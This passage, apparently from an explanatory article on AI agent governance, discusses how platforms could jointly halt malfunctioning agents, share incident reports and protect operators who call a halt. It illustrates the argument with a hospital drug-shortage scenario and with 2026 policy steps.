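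The project could see the submitted code and the activity of those accounts, but not the test behind them. Its maintainer could refuse the code, but stopping the agent was up to the institute running it. A maintainer in this position needs a quick way to find out who is running an agent and ask them to stop it, which is the practical case for identity binding.

### What a halt across platforms would need

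Some failures spread through services that many platforms share, such as a tool registry. Reid and colleagues note that the parts of a response already exist separately. Markets have circuit breakers, registries can restore earlier versions of software, and computer emergency response teams coordinate during cyberattacks. But nobody has combined them for agents, and in August 2026 the researchers reported that no standards body had brought the operators together to do so.

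A body that convenes the platforms that agents use would have to settle who can call a halt, what evidence they need and who can end it, but it would not need to own the platforms. Under the rules in force in 2010, a large enough fall in the Dow would have halted the New York Stock Exchange, and the other exchanges had agreed to halt with it. Those exchanges knew one another and shared a regulator, whereas the platforms may be in different countries and have no existing relationship.

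The platforms would also need to share incident reports. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database mostly record harms that have already become public, and companies often don't disclose less visible failures because they want to protect their reputations. Reid and colleagues recommend that federations require their members to report incidents to one another. A report that two orders had relied on the same stock level would be useful to every distributor with a similar agent, even if no patient had gone without the drug.

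Whoever calls the halt would also need legal protection, because without it they may wait until the harm is certain. If a marketplace operator stopped all orders for the drug because of a false alarm, sellers could sue for lost sales and a hospital could sue over a missed delivery. The operator can protect itself through its contracts with members, but those contracts don't bind outsiders. Competitors that jointly refuse to deal with a supplier may also face claims that they organized a boycott. A law could protect operators that call a halt in good faith, as long as they record their evidence and a regulator reviews it soon afterward.

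Governments took only partial steps in 2026. Since January, California has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. That rule covers severe failures, so a shortage caused by ordinary ordering agents would be unlikely to qualify, and 15 days is too slow to stop a failure in progress. Bucknall and colleagues report that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has begun work on standards for AI agents. The agency could bring together operators from many countries, but a standard alone would not give anyone the power to halt agents.

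The four organizations in the hospital example could start smaller, by agreeing in advance on how they will respond together to a shortage. Reid and colleagues advise members of a federation to prepare this way for a data leak. Each organization could name a person who can pause its agent, and they could all agree that the warehouse company will alert the others when it can't fill a request. With that alert, Hospital B would have learned about the missing vials on Wednesday, as soon as the driver did, and Hospital A could have offered some of its own.
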